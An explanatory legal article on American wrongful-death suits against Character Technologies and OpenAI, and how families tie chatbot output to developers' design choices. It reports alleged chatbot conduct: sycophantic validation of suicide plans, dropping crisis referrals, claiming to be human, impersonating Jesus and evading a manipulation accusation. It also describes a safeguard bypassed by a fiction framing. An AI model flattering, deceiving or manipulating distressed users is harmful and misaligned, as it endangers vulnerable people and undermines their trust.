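# How chatbot suicide lawsuits attribute a system's conduct to its developer

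## The lawsuits and the legal terms they use

Since October 2024, families have sued in American courts over the suicides of relatives who had talked at length with chatbots. The main defendants are Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The families allege that the chatbots' output, the text they generated, encouraged or deepened their relatives' wish to die. The companies deny responsibility.

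A chatbot is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and the law does not recognise it as having a state of mind, so nobody can prove that it meant harm. If a human had sent the same messages, a court could ask what that person knew and intended. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes an April 2025 essay on the engineering side of this problem by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei writes that a video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it in, whereas nobody can explain precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. A family therefore has to find fault in something a company or a person did, knew or failed to do, and then connect the chatbot's output to it. This legal step, from a system's output to someone who must answer for it, is called attribution.

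### The two lead cases

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14, after long conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. She sued the company, its co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, alleging that her son died because of his interactions with the app. Her lawyers describe it as the first wrongful death suit in the country to make this kind of claim against an AI company.

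Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in the spring of 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and cut him off from the people close to him. They have since amended their complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit and states the plaintiff's allegations) to accuse the company of a more deliberate kind of fault. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denies the allegations and attributes the death, so far as it has any single cause, to what it calls Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT.

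### What the families have to prove

The claims in both cases come from tort law, the part of civil law that makes one party pay for harm done to another. Most of the later complaints make the same few claims.

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The families mostly allege a design defect, which is a fault in how the developer planned the product, so every copy has it. For example, a car has a design defect if its fuel tank sits where an ordinary rear-end collision will rupture it. A loose bolt in one car is a manufacturing defect, since other cars from the same assembly line may be fine. California courts accept two kinds of proof of a design defect. The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable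 way, or the court can weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, with the feasibility of a safer design as an important factor.

In a separate claim, failure to warn, a family alleges that the maker did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. The family can lose the design-defect claim and still win this one, because a product can be as safe as possible and still carry a danger that users needed to be told about.

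OpenAI's filings in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* call ChatGPT "a software-based service", as National Law Review noted. The wording has some significance because strict liability applies to products and generally not to services.

Negligence does not depend on that label. The plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Families usually plead negligence alongside strict liability on the same facts, but negligence concerns the company's conduct rather than its product. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege, for instance, that it rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. Some of them also plead negligence per se, in which the plaintiff uses the violation of a statute to show carelessness, most often the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide.

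When the user has died, the lawsuit includes two claims. A wrongful death claim belongs to the surviving relatives and compensates them for their own loss. A survival claim is the one the dead person could have brought had he lived, and it passes to his estate or heirs. The court papers therefore name the Raines "individually and as successors-in-interest" to their son. California generally allows punitive damages (an award meant to punish) on a survival claim but not on a wrongful death claim.

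### *Garcia*: an order on the pleadings, then a settlement

Character Technologies moved to dismiss *Garcia* before either side had presented evidence. A motion to dismiss is a request to end a claim early because it would fail even if every alleged fact were true, so a court can rule on it without determining what happened to Sewell Setzer. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides hosted by George Mason University, quotes the company as arguing that the First Amendment barred the suit, that product liability law did not cover a service or "intangible content and ideas", and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty the company owed.

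A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy for them. The judge need not accept the plaintiff's legal conclusions, and in federal court the alleged facts must add up to a plausible claim, but the judge does not test whether they are true. A claim that fails is dismissed. Otherwise, the case goes on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and give testimony, and then perhaps to trial. A plaintiff who defeats the motion has not yet proved anything about the death and must do so if the case reaches trial.

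In an order filed on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway denied the motion in part and let most of the claims proceed, including strict liability and negligence. On 15 July she refused to certify the order for immediate appeal. A losing party normally needs that certification to appeal a ruling in the middle of a case.

Some commentary overstates what the order decided. Bloomberg Government wrote that Judge Conway rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. According to National Law Review, she was not prepared to hold that the output is protected speech, which leaves more room for a different answer later. National Law Review also says the court determined that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of these claims, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remains open. These two accounts probably conflict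 less than they seem to, because Judge Conway accepted that the claims, as Garcia had written them, could proceed as product claims, but she made no finding after hearing evidence and will not now make one.

News that the parties had settled *Garcia* and four other cases came on 7 January 2026. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups that brought the suit, still listed *Garcia* as active on 18 February, which may mean only that the paperwork was unfinished. A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff gives up the claim, usually for money, and the defendant usually admits nothing. No judge or jury decides who was right. Character Technologies may have settled because it expected to lose, or because it wanted to avoid a public trial over a child's death whatever the verdict, and the settlement alone doesn't show which.

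Lawyers can and do still cite the May 2025 order, the best-known decision in this area. It is the ruling of a single federal trial judge, so other courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Nobody has proved the facts it relies on, and no higher court has reviewed its legal reasoning, because the settlement ended the ordinary route to an appeal.

### The cases against OpenAI

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, the two organisations behind *Garcia*, filed seven suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Los Angeles and San Francisco. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a note on product liability by the law firm McGuireWoods, uses one of them, *Shamblin*, as its example of the new theories. Eight days after filing, the lawyers asked the California courts to put the seven cases and *Raine* under one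 judge. Their petition is available through *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, which fairly warns that the petition is partisan. The table lists the plaintiffs' allegations in the eight cases.

| Case | User and age | Alleged harm | Crime cited for negligence per se |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | Adam Raine, 16 | Death by suicide | None |
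| *Lacey* | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Death by suicide | Aiding suicide |
| *Shamblin* | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Death by suicide | Aiding suicide; manslaughter |
| *Enneking* | Joshua Enneking, 26 | Death by suicide | Aiding suicide |
| *Fox* | Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | Death by suicide | Aiding suicide |
| *Irwin* | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | None |
| *Madden* | Hannah Madden, 32 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | None |
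| *Brooks* | Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusional disorder | None |

All eight concern GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time, and harm that arose in or after April 2025.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Four more suits had joined by then, making twelve. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen after the hearing on 30 January. The extra one may be *Knowlton*, which the plaintiffs' lawyers had listed on a spreadsheet for the judge. He left it out because he had no sign that they had given proper notice of it. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which sues for the estate of a woman killed by her son.

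Coordination puts the cases before one judge, who can manage the shared documents, witnesses and legal arguments together. Each case keeps its own facts, and the judge need not try them all at once. The order does not address whether ChatGPT is defective or whether OpenAI was careless. Its only effect on the law was to delay rulings, because Judge Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over, and the stay barred further proceedings on challenges to the pleadings. In California such a challenge is usually a demurrer, the state's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, so the court could not issue a ruling corresponding to Judge Conway's while the stay lasted.

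At a hearing on 24 July 2026, a judge in San Francisco was planning the next steps in the litigation. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that about two dozen suits were pending, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. As far as public reports show, by early December 2026 no judge had ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date in the coordinated cases, and no jury had decided whether a chatbot's developer is liable for a user's suicide.

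One related suit is proceeding separately in federal court. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank sued on behalf of her estate, and its suit is among the twelve coordinated cases. In December 2025 Emily Lyons, who represents his estate, sued OpenAI in the federal court in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions until he believed his mother was trying to kill him. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss *Lyons* because it was "parallel" to the state case, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

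On 13 April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasons at some length. He found that a result in state court might not settle the federal case, because whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He decided which courts may hear the dispute and did not reach product liability. No later ruling from him on the merits is publicly known.

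People filed more complaints through the rest of 2026. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). That summer a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, which it expects to join the coordinated cases. Two are by people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis and who are now recovering. The third is by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died on 22 April 2026.

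The Habibs' account, reported in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), differs from the earlier ones. They describe a boy with no history of mental illness or pattern of heavy use, whose questions about Stoic philosophy led over three months to conversations about suicide. Those conversations began in January 2026. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February, so unless he had other access to it, a different model must have produced the later replies. A complaint about GPT-4o's particular faults would not cover those replies.

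The coordinated litigation also extends beyond suicide. On 27 October the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. She died after coming off her seizure medication on a schedule that they say ChatGPT designed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the case joins the coordinated claims and that OpenAI had not yet answered it in court.

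OpenAI has also raised defences in federal court against lawsuits over violence by ChatGPT users against other people. In September it asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reported a similar filing in California on 18 November, in which OpenAI contends that psychotherapists' duty to alert the authorities to a patient's credible threats should not extend to it. Either court could rule on these claims of harm to third parties before any court decides what OpenAI owed to the users who died.

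## The plaintiffs' case: harmful replies come from design decisions

The families' lawyers trace a harmful reply back to a decision that people made, rather than trying to prove that a chatbot wanted anyone to die. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* has the fullest version of this argument, and one exchange in it shows all the steps.

1. A harmful reply. In April 2025 Adam Raine typed that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT's output included the statement that he did not owe them survival, and an offer to help him write them a letter.
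2. A feature. The Raines allege that the reply came from a model designed to validate whatever the user expressed and to prolong the conversation.
3. A company decision. They allege that OpenAI chose those traits to win the market, and that its instructions told the model never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health.
4. A safer design. They allege that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse a subject outright, had once done so for suicide, and could have done so here.

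The plaintiffs trace the harmful reply to a product feature, because otherwise it would be one bad output among billions. They then trace the feature to a design decision, which connects the reply to a company or person. They also identify a safer design, since the law does not treat a product as defective just because someone was harmed while using it.

Plaintiffs' lawyers also have a tactical reason to base their claims on a chatbot's design features rather than on what it said. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, Judge Conway accepted Character.AI as a product only where the defect lay in the app's design and not in the ideas or expressions within it.

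### Six features and the decisions behind them

ChatGPT's memory feature saves details from a user's conversations and draws on them in later ones. OpenAI turned it on by default, and both Adam Raine and Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died in July 2025, left it on. Alice's mother, Kristie Carrier, is the Canadian plaintiff who sued in June 2026. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, she dates the feature to September 2024, the month Adam began using ChatGPT regularly. The alleged decision is unusually concrete because someone at OpenAI must have chosen the default setting.

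The plaintiffs allege that the system used its memory of the user to make replies more intimate but failed to use it to detect an emergency. The Raines allege that the memory held Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline", but that OpenAI had programmed the model to assume innocent intent with each new message. This implies that a safer design would use memory for its safeguards as well as for conversation. Megan Garcia's original complaint contains little about memory beyond Character.AI's marketing promise that its characters would remember the user, but Garcia (2025) listed memory among the harmful features in her Senate testimony.

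Of the four complaints, Garcia's in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) describes human mannerisms in the most detail. She alleges that Character.AI displays the dots that messaging apps use to show a person typing, although no person is. She also alleges that the company programs characters to stutter and make sounds like "Uhm", and that many characters insist they are human when a user asks. She proposes removing the typing dots, the hesitation sounds, the human-sounding voices, and the words "I" and "me", and having characters identify themselves as AI when asked. She also points to two individuals, Shazeer and De Freitas. In a Google paper on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, they and their co-authors acknowledged that people extend social expectations to human-like systems even when they know the systems aren't human.

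Some of these mannerisms are better evidence of a design decision than others. Somebody wrote the code that displays the typing dots, but the model may have learned hesitation sounds from human text, in which case the company decided to leave them in.

The Raines make a similar complaint about GPT-4o's first-person pronouns and expressions of empathy. Kristie Carrier cites Altman's 2023 remark that *Her*, a film about a man's emotional relationship with an AI, had partly inspired OpenAI. She treats this as an admission that the company made its product human-like on purpose, though it is weak evidence about any particular feature.

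Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 and sued in 2026. In *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, he alleges that GPT-4o generated replies in the voice of Jesus over several days and never told him that he was talking to software. He typed that what he was reading was "GPT manipulation", and he alleges that the reply evaded the accusation.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Kristie Carrier's best example is an exchange in which GPT-4o's output suggested that her daughter Alice call a crisis line. Alice objected that crisis lines were useless, and the next reply dropped the suggestion and repeated her objections. Carrier alleges that OpenAI had programmed the model to put users' preferences and engagement above their safety.

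All three complaints against OpenAI quote the company's own statement that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The dates limit how far this apparent admission helps the plaintiffs. OpenAI published the statement on 29 April 2025 to explain an update it had released and withdrawn that month. According to Kristie Carrier, the update came a few days after 17 April. Lines attempted suicide in late March and Adam Raine died on 11 April, both before the update. Alice Carrier died on 2 July, two months after the withdrawal. Her mother alleges that further updates had a similar effect, and she may be right, but each plaintiff will need evidence about the version running at the time.

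The fourth feature is the invitation to keep talking. The Raines allege that when Adam mentioned suicide, ChatGPT's replies expressed concern and then extended the discussion, often ending with an offer to talk more. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. Garcia alleges that a Character.AI character kept bringing up suicide after Sewell had mentioned it. The plaintiffs attribute this to commercial choices, alleging that OpenAI wanted users' time and Character.AI wanted minors' conversations as training data.

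The Raines infer OpenAI's decision mainly from the pattern of replies, which they say were "not random". Their closest documentary evidence is the instruction not to quit the conversation. Because the same passage includes an instruction to encourage users to seek support, OpenAI can argue that it meant to avoid abandoning people in distress.

Weak age checks matter most in *Garcia*. Garcia alleges that Character.AI obtained an app-store rating of 12 and over by misrepresenting its product, and that the rating rose to 17 and over only around July 2024, some months after Sewell died. The company did not ask for proof of age or require payment, and Sewell had mentioned his age in his chats. In her brief against the motion to dismiss, Garcia argued that the lack of age checks and of a filter for obscene material were design defects, not speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product,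 Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The Raines object that OpenAI's parental controls, introduced after they sued, are optional and do not stop a child from opening an account alone.

An age check would not have helped Alice Carrier, who was 24, or Lines, who is 34. Lines bases his case on disability instead of youth, which the earlier plaintiffs had emphasized. He argues that California businesses must consider disabled customers, and that OpenAI gave people with serious mental illness an inferior and more dangerous product.

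The last feature is that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows. On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over long ones. The Raines also cite figures from the system card for GPT-5, a document in which OpenAI reports a model's test results. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test consisted of one prompt, but 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed the model for long conversations but tested it almost entirely on single questions, instead of testing it the way people use it.

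The Raines then play this point down. They call OpenAI's talk of fading safeguards a distraction from its removal of the old refusal rule, and they allege that Adam often received no warning even in a first exchange. A plaintiff may plead alternative theories, but a jury may want to know which fault the family blames, because better training for long conversations would fix the fading safeguards, while a firm rule would replace the one OpenAI removed.

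The plaintiffs are much less specific about who made the design decisions than about what those decisions were. They mostly attribute the features to the companies as a whole. They accuse Altman chiefly of bringing forward GPT-4o's launch and cutting short its safety testing, and the Raines also sue ten unnamed "John Doe" employees whom they hope to identify later. Strict liability does not require the plaintiffs to identify the engineer responsible, but a claim against an individual must state what that person did.

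### How the argument changed from 2024 to 2026

Character.AI's users can create characters, so the company could try to blame whoever created the one Sewell talked to, a problem the OpenAI plaintiffs do not have. Much of Garcia's original complaint is therefore about who controls what a character says. A user can supply a name, a tagline, a short description, a greeting and a longer "definition". Garcia alleges that the company's model generates everything a character says except the greeting, and that the character's creator cannot read other people's conversations with it.

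Her side ran tests to support this, using an account for a supposed 13-year-old. The tester created a character and instructed it never to kiss anyone, but after a few exchanges the output described a kiss. Another character, instructed never to tell stories, told one on request. The tests took about two hours, so they show that instructions can fail but not how often. They also help rule out the user who created a character as the author of a harmful reply.

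This was the first of several versions of her complaint. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida) concerned an amended version. Garcia filed another in the summer of 2025, with more detail on the app's technical design, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

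Garcia and the Raines also blame different design decisions. Garcia emphasizes training data. She alleges that Character.AI trained its model on material known to include toxic and sexual content, fed children's conversations back into it, and so taught the system to reproduce the harm. The Raines rely more on written instructions. They read the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, as a sequence of three steps: acknowledge the user's emotion, reassure, and keep the conversation going. They divide ChatGPT's replies to Adam, including those from his last night, into the same three steps.

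This argument ties a particular reply to a company document more closely than anything else in the four complaints, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Raines assembled the three steps from a longer document that also had rules against normalising harmful behaviour and encouraging self-harm. A reply approving of a suicide plan follows one part of the document and breaks another. The Raines answer that OpenAI wrote contradictory rules in a hurry, which made some failure inevitable. Second, a published document changes a model's output only if the developer uses it in training or in the model's operating instructions, so the plaintiffs will have to prove how OpenAI used this one.

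*Carrier* mainly adds a comparison of ChatGPT's replies over time. In March 2024 Alice asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and it recommended a trusted person, a helpline, therapy and a safety plan. Her mother alleges that the replies stayed appropriate until OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and she names the updates of November 2024, January 2025 and April 2025. In a June 2025 reply, ChatGPT offered to be the "person" who sat with Alice in the darkness.

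An update is a plausible cause when the same user gets worse answers on the same subject afterward, but Alice's chat history alone can't show that it was the cause. Her conversations had also become longer and more personal, and the memory feature had been introduced in the meantime. Even in her last days the replies were mixed, with some giving a crisis number and one refusing to help her die. Rerunning her messages on the older and newer versions might separate the update's effect from the others.

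Lines's comparison instead relies on a later change to ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress. On 30 October, Lines asked GPT-4o to speak with the voice of God again, and it declined to impersonate a divine being. He argues that OpenAI could have done this all along. California generally bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict liability. The October update may therefore help him more on his strict liability claim, but it does not show whether the fix was feasible seven months earlier.

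Both 2026 complaints also rely on section 1714.46(b) of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, which would prevent OpenAI from attributing the harm to the model alone. The plaintiffs still have to prove a defect and that it caused the harm. Both plaintiffs were injured before the section took effect, so OpenAI may also dispute whether it applies to them.

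### The two tests for a design defect

California's two tests come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a state supreme court case about a man hurt while operating a loader at a building site.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a jury judges a product's design by how safe an ordinary consumer would expect it to be in any reasonably foreseeable use, not just the recommended ones. If a developer can reasonably foresee that lonely or suicidal people will confide in its chatbot, the jury judges the design on that use too.

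Under *Barker*'s risk-benefit test, a jury may weigh how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the burden shifts to the defendant to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so the developer loses if the evidence on that question is evenly balanced.

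Under one test the jury looks at how the product performed, and under the other it weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Neither test requires the jury to decide what the product "meant", a question that didn't arise in 1978 because the product was a loader, which has no intentions. Product liability therefore suits the plaintiffs well. They can use a chatbot's message as evidence of how a product behaves, without the hard questions about knowledge and purpose that the same message would raise if a friend had sent it.

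The OpenAI plaintiffs plead both tests. The Raines allege that an ordinary consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then provide suicide instructions, or expect safety features to degrade in normal use. Lines alleges that a consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis. Kristie Carrier's complaint contains the same sentence, although her account of Alice's death is about despair and a failing relationship and hardly about delusions. The sentence fits her account poorly on a point her lawyers have to prove, though she can probably amend it.

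*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) could prevent all the California plaintiffs from using the consumer-expectations test. In that case, the California Supreme Court limited the test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience, and required the risk-benefit test for disputes about complex technical design. Plaintiffs can argue that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week and know roughly what to expect of it, but OpenAI can respond that few of them know how well a language model can detect a suicidal user. The *Garcia* plaintiffs didn't face this question because their case was under Florida law.

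### The tests applied to one design

Suppose a user tells a general-purpose chatbot that he has a plan to kill himself. Under one design, the chatbot continues the conversation with sympathetic replies, mentions a crisis line, and ends each message with a question. Under another, it interrupts with a fixed message that says it is software and cannot give the support he needs, and provides a number to call. Clinicians recommended a message much like this to OpenAI in a September 2025 open letter, which the Raines cite. After interrupting, the chatbot could end the conversation, or it could redirect, letting him talk about other things and repeating the referral whenever he returned to the plan.

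Under the consumer expectations test, a chatbot that keeps talking to a user in distress is not obviously defective. Many people would expect it to stay kind, and some would be shocked if it cut the user off. The answer changes if the replies also approve of the user's suicide plan or supply information that helps him carry it out, as the Raines allege ChatGPT's did. Hardly anyone expects a product they use for homework to do that. On this test, the family's case depends more on what the chatbot generated than on its continuing the conversation.

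Under the risk-benefit test, the danger is as grave as it can be. For its likelihood, Lines cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. (Lines's matching figure for psychosis and mania, about 800,000, is wrong, because 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000.) The estimate counts people at risk, not people harmed by the design. Nobody has published how many more of them come to harm under one design than under the other, which is the number a court would most want.

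The disadvantages of interrupting depend on how often it happens to the wrong person. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million and wrongly picks out 1% of everyone else. It would interrupt about 1.1 million people at risk and 8 million who were not, such as novelists, nurses and people grieving for a relative. If an interruption ends the conversation, that is a serious drawback, and some of the people at risk would lose the only conversation they were having. If it redirects, most of the 8 million see a phone number they don't need and carry on. Redirection is therefore easier to defend than a hard stop, even though the Raines' complaint puts more emphasis on ending the conversation. OpenAI could also set the detector to react only to explicit statements, such as many of Adam Raine's, but it would then miss vaguer ones.

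The plaintiffs' most effective argument on feasibility compares how ChatGPT handles suicide with how it handles copyright. The Raines allege that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics and film scripts, and they quote its refusal to reproduce Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. They also quote OpenAI's explanation, given in copyright litigation in June 2025, that training teaches the model to stop when an answer would be harmful, even if it could produce one. They argue that OpenAI had therefore built the means to refuse and chose not to apply it to suicide. Lines alleges more bluntly that the company will stop a conversation to protect publishers but not to protect vulnerable users.

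The comparison is powerful, but the examples prove less than the plaintiffs claim. In each one, ChatGPT refused a single request without ending the conversation, and in one case it declined to produce an image of a public figure for Adam, then offered other help. A request for the text of a named book is also easier to detect than a disclosure of suicidal intent, which may be indirect or presented as fiction. By the Raines' own account, ChatGPT at first resisted one of Adam's questions about methods, then answered when he said he was creating a character. Their stronger argument is therefore that ChatGPT's refusal was too easy to overcome. Kristie Carrier's complaint leaves out the copyright comparison and alleges that OpenAI could end harmful conversations automatically.

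The Raines also argue that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI had already used one. Its 2022 guidelines required a refusal for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The Raines read this as a ban on discussing suicide at all, which goes further than the words they quote, but even a narrower reading would cover a reply that praised a suicide plan. They will need to reconcile their dates, since they place the rule's removal in May 2024 in their factual account and in February 2025 in their design-defect claim.

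### "Not a glitch"

The Raines write that Adam's death was the predictable result of deliberate design choices, "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". Similar claims recur throughout these cases. Kristie Carrier alleges that the chatbot performed exactly as OpenAI intended. When Garcia sued, her lawyer, Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, said that "the deception is by design".

The phrase presents one reply in one teenager's chat history as a design defect, a property of every copy of the product. The word "predictable" supports the negligence claim, which requires the plaintiff to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. "Deliberate" attributes the reply to people's choices and supports punitive damages, for which the plaintiffs allege that the company consciously disregarded users' safety.

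Strict liability requires much less than proof that the chatbot worked as intended. A car whose brakes fail once in ten thousand stops has a defective design even if the failures surprise its engineers. A chatbot that occasionally and unpredictably encourages suicide could also fail both *Barker* tests, so a family could concede that the reply was a glitch and still win. The claim that the chatbot worked as intended is also hard to reconcile with the allegation that its safeguards fade in long conversations, since a safeguard that fades isn't working as its designers intended. The two allegations are consistent only if "by design" means that the company chose a design that would foreseeably lead to such failures, a meaning the plaintiffs can defend. Taken literally, "exactly as intended" would mean that OpenAI wanted its users to die, which the plaintiffs aren't trying to prove.

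Even the weaker meaning requires evidence about how training works, and the complaints offer little. A developer trains a language model on a huge body of text, then trains it further to produce the kinds of reply the developer prefers, and adds written instructions. The finished model generates each reply from learned probabilities. Garcia acknowledges in her complaint that nobody can guarantee such a system will follow a user's specifications, and her tests were meant to show it ignoring them. This supports her argument that the harmful replies did not come from the user who wrote the character. But a developer could argue that if written instructions do not reliably control the output, the company's instructions may not have produced the replies either.

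The plaintiffs need evidence that a feature made replies of this kind more likely. They do not have to explain every word, which Amodei concedes in his essay that nobody can do. The 73.5% score illustrates this kind of evidence. GPT-4o gave an acceptable result about three times in four on that test, so its failure rate was predictable even though individual failures were not. In discovery the families could ask for OpenAI's internal comparisons between versions, or have experts run a user's messages through the model many times, with memory on and off or under different instructions, and count the harmful replies. Because GPT-4o is gone from the consumer app, they would need OpenAI to have kept the exact versions.

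What a family has to prove depends on the safer design it proposes. To show that less sycophantic training would have prevented a reply, it must show what sycophantic training does, which requires experts, experiments and an argument about probabilities. An automatic stop avoids this, because if the conversation had ended when Adam disclosed his plan, its later replies would not exist, whatever in the training produced them. The Raines would have to prove only that OpenAI could have detected the disclosure and that stopping was the better design. Causation is therefore simplest to prove with an automatic stop, but this is also the design OpenAI can most easily attack for its drawbacks for other users.

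## The developers' case: lawful information, a service and the user's own choices

In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued mainly about the legal status of a chatbot's output, while in *Raine*, OpenAI argued mainly about what happened in the chats and what Adam Raine did. In newer suits over a mass shooting in Florida, OpenAI argues about both what its system is and what its user did.

### Character Technologies' motion to dismiss

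Character Technologies filed its motion on 24 January 2025. In an American Enterprise Institute article, *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, Calvert (2025) identifies three main arguments in the motion. The company made two free speech arguments, that Garcia was suing over "expressive content" and that a win for her would violate users' right to receive it. It also argued that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas.

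The company's best support was precedent. It told the court that judges had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide, before hearing any evidence. Law360 quotes it as saying that its chatbots are new but "the principles requiring dismissal are long settled". If that is right, Garcia is in the same position as earlier families who sued over harmful media, most of whom lost.

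Calvert supports the service argument with a 2023 ruling in which a California judge held that social media platforms are not products. The same judge let the plaintiffs' negligence claim go ahead, so classing the chatbot as a service would probably not have been enough to end Garcia's suit. Character Technologies also needed to show that it owed Sewell Setzer no duty of care. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Judge Conway disagreed at the pleading stage, holding that Garcia had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk of harm.

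The other defendants tried to separate themselves from the company. Google said it had played no role in the death. The founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. In a sworn declaration from August 2025, included in the exhibits to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), Shazeer states that Character Technologies had its own lawyers, accountants and funding, that he drew a salary from it, and that he has had nothing to do with it since he left in August 2024. Garcia's lawyers replied that he had been its chief executive, sole director, majority shareholder and main technical architect, so its decisions were really his. Shazeer says he became a minority shareholder in 2023, so the two descriptions of his shareholding may both be accurate for different dates. Even if a court attributes a chatbot's output to a company, the plaintiff needs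 a further argument to hold the people who ran it responsible.

### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI responded to the Raines on 25 November 2025 with an answer, the document in which a defendant admits or denies the allegations and lists its defences. These defences can be inconsistent with each other. A defendant does not seek a ruling by filing an answer, so no court has yet tested what OpenAI wrote.

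Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's central claim that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards. Insurance Journal (2025) reports OpenAI's further claim that, in his last weeks, Adam said he had repeatedly asked people in his life for help and they had ignored him.

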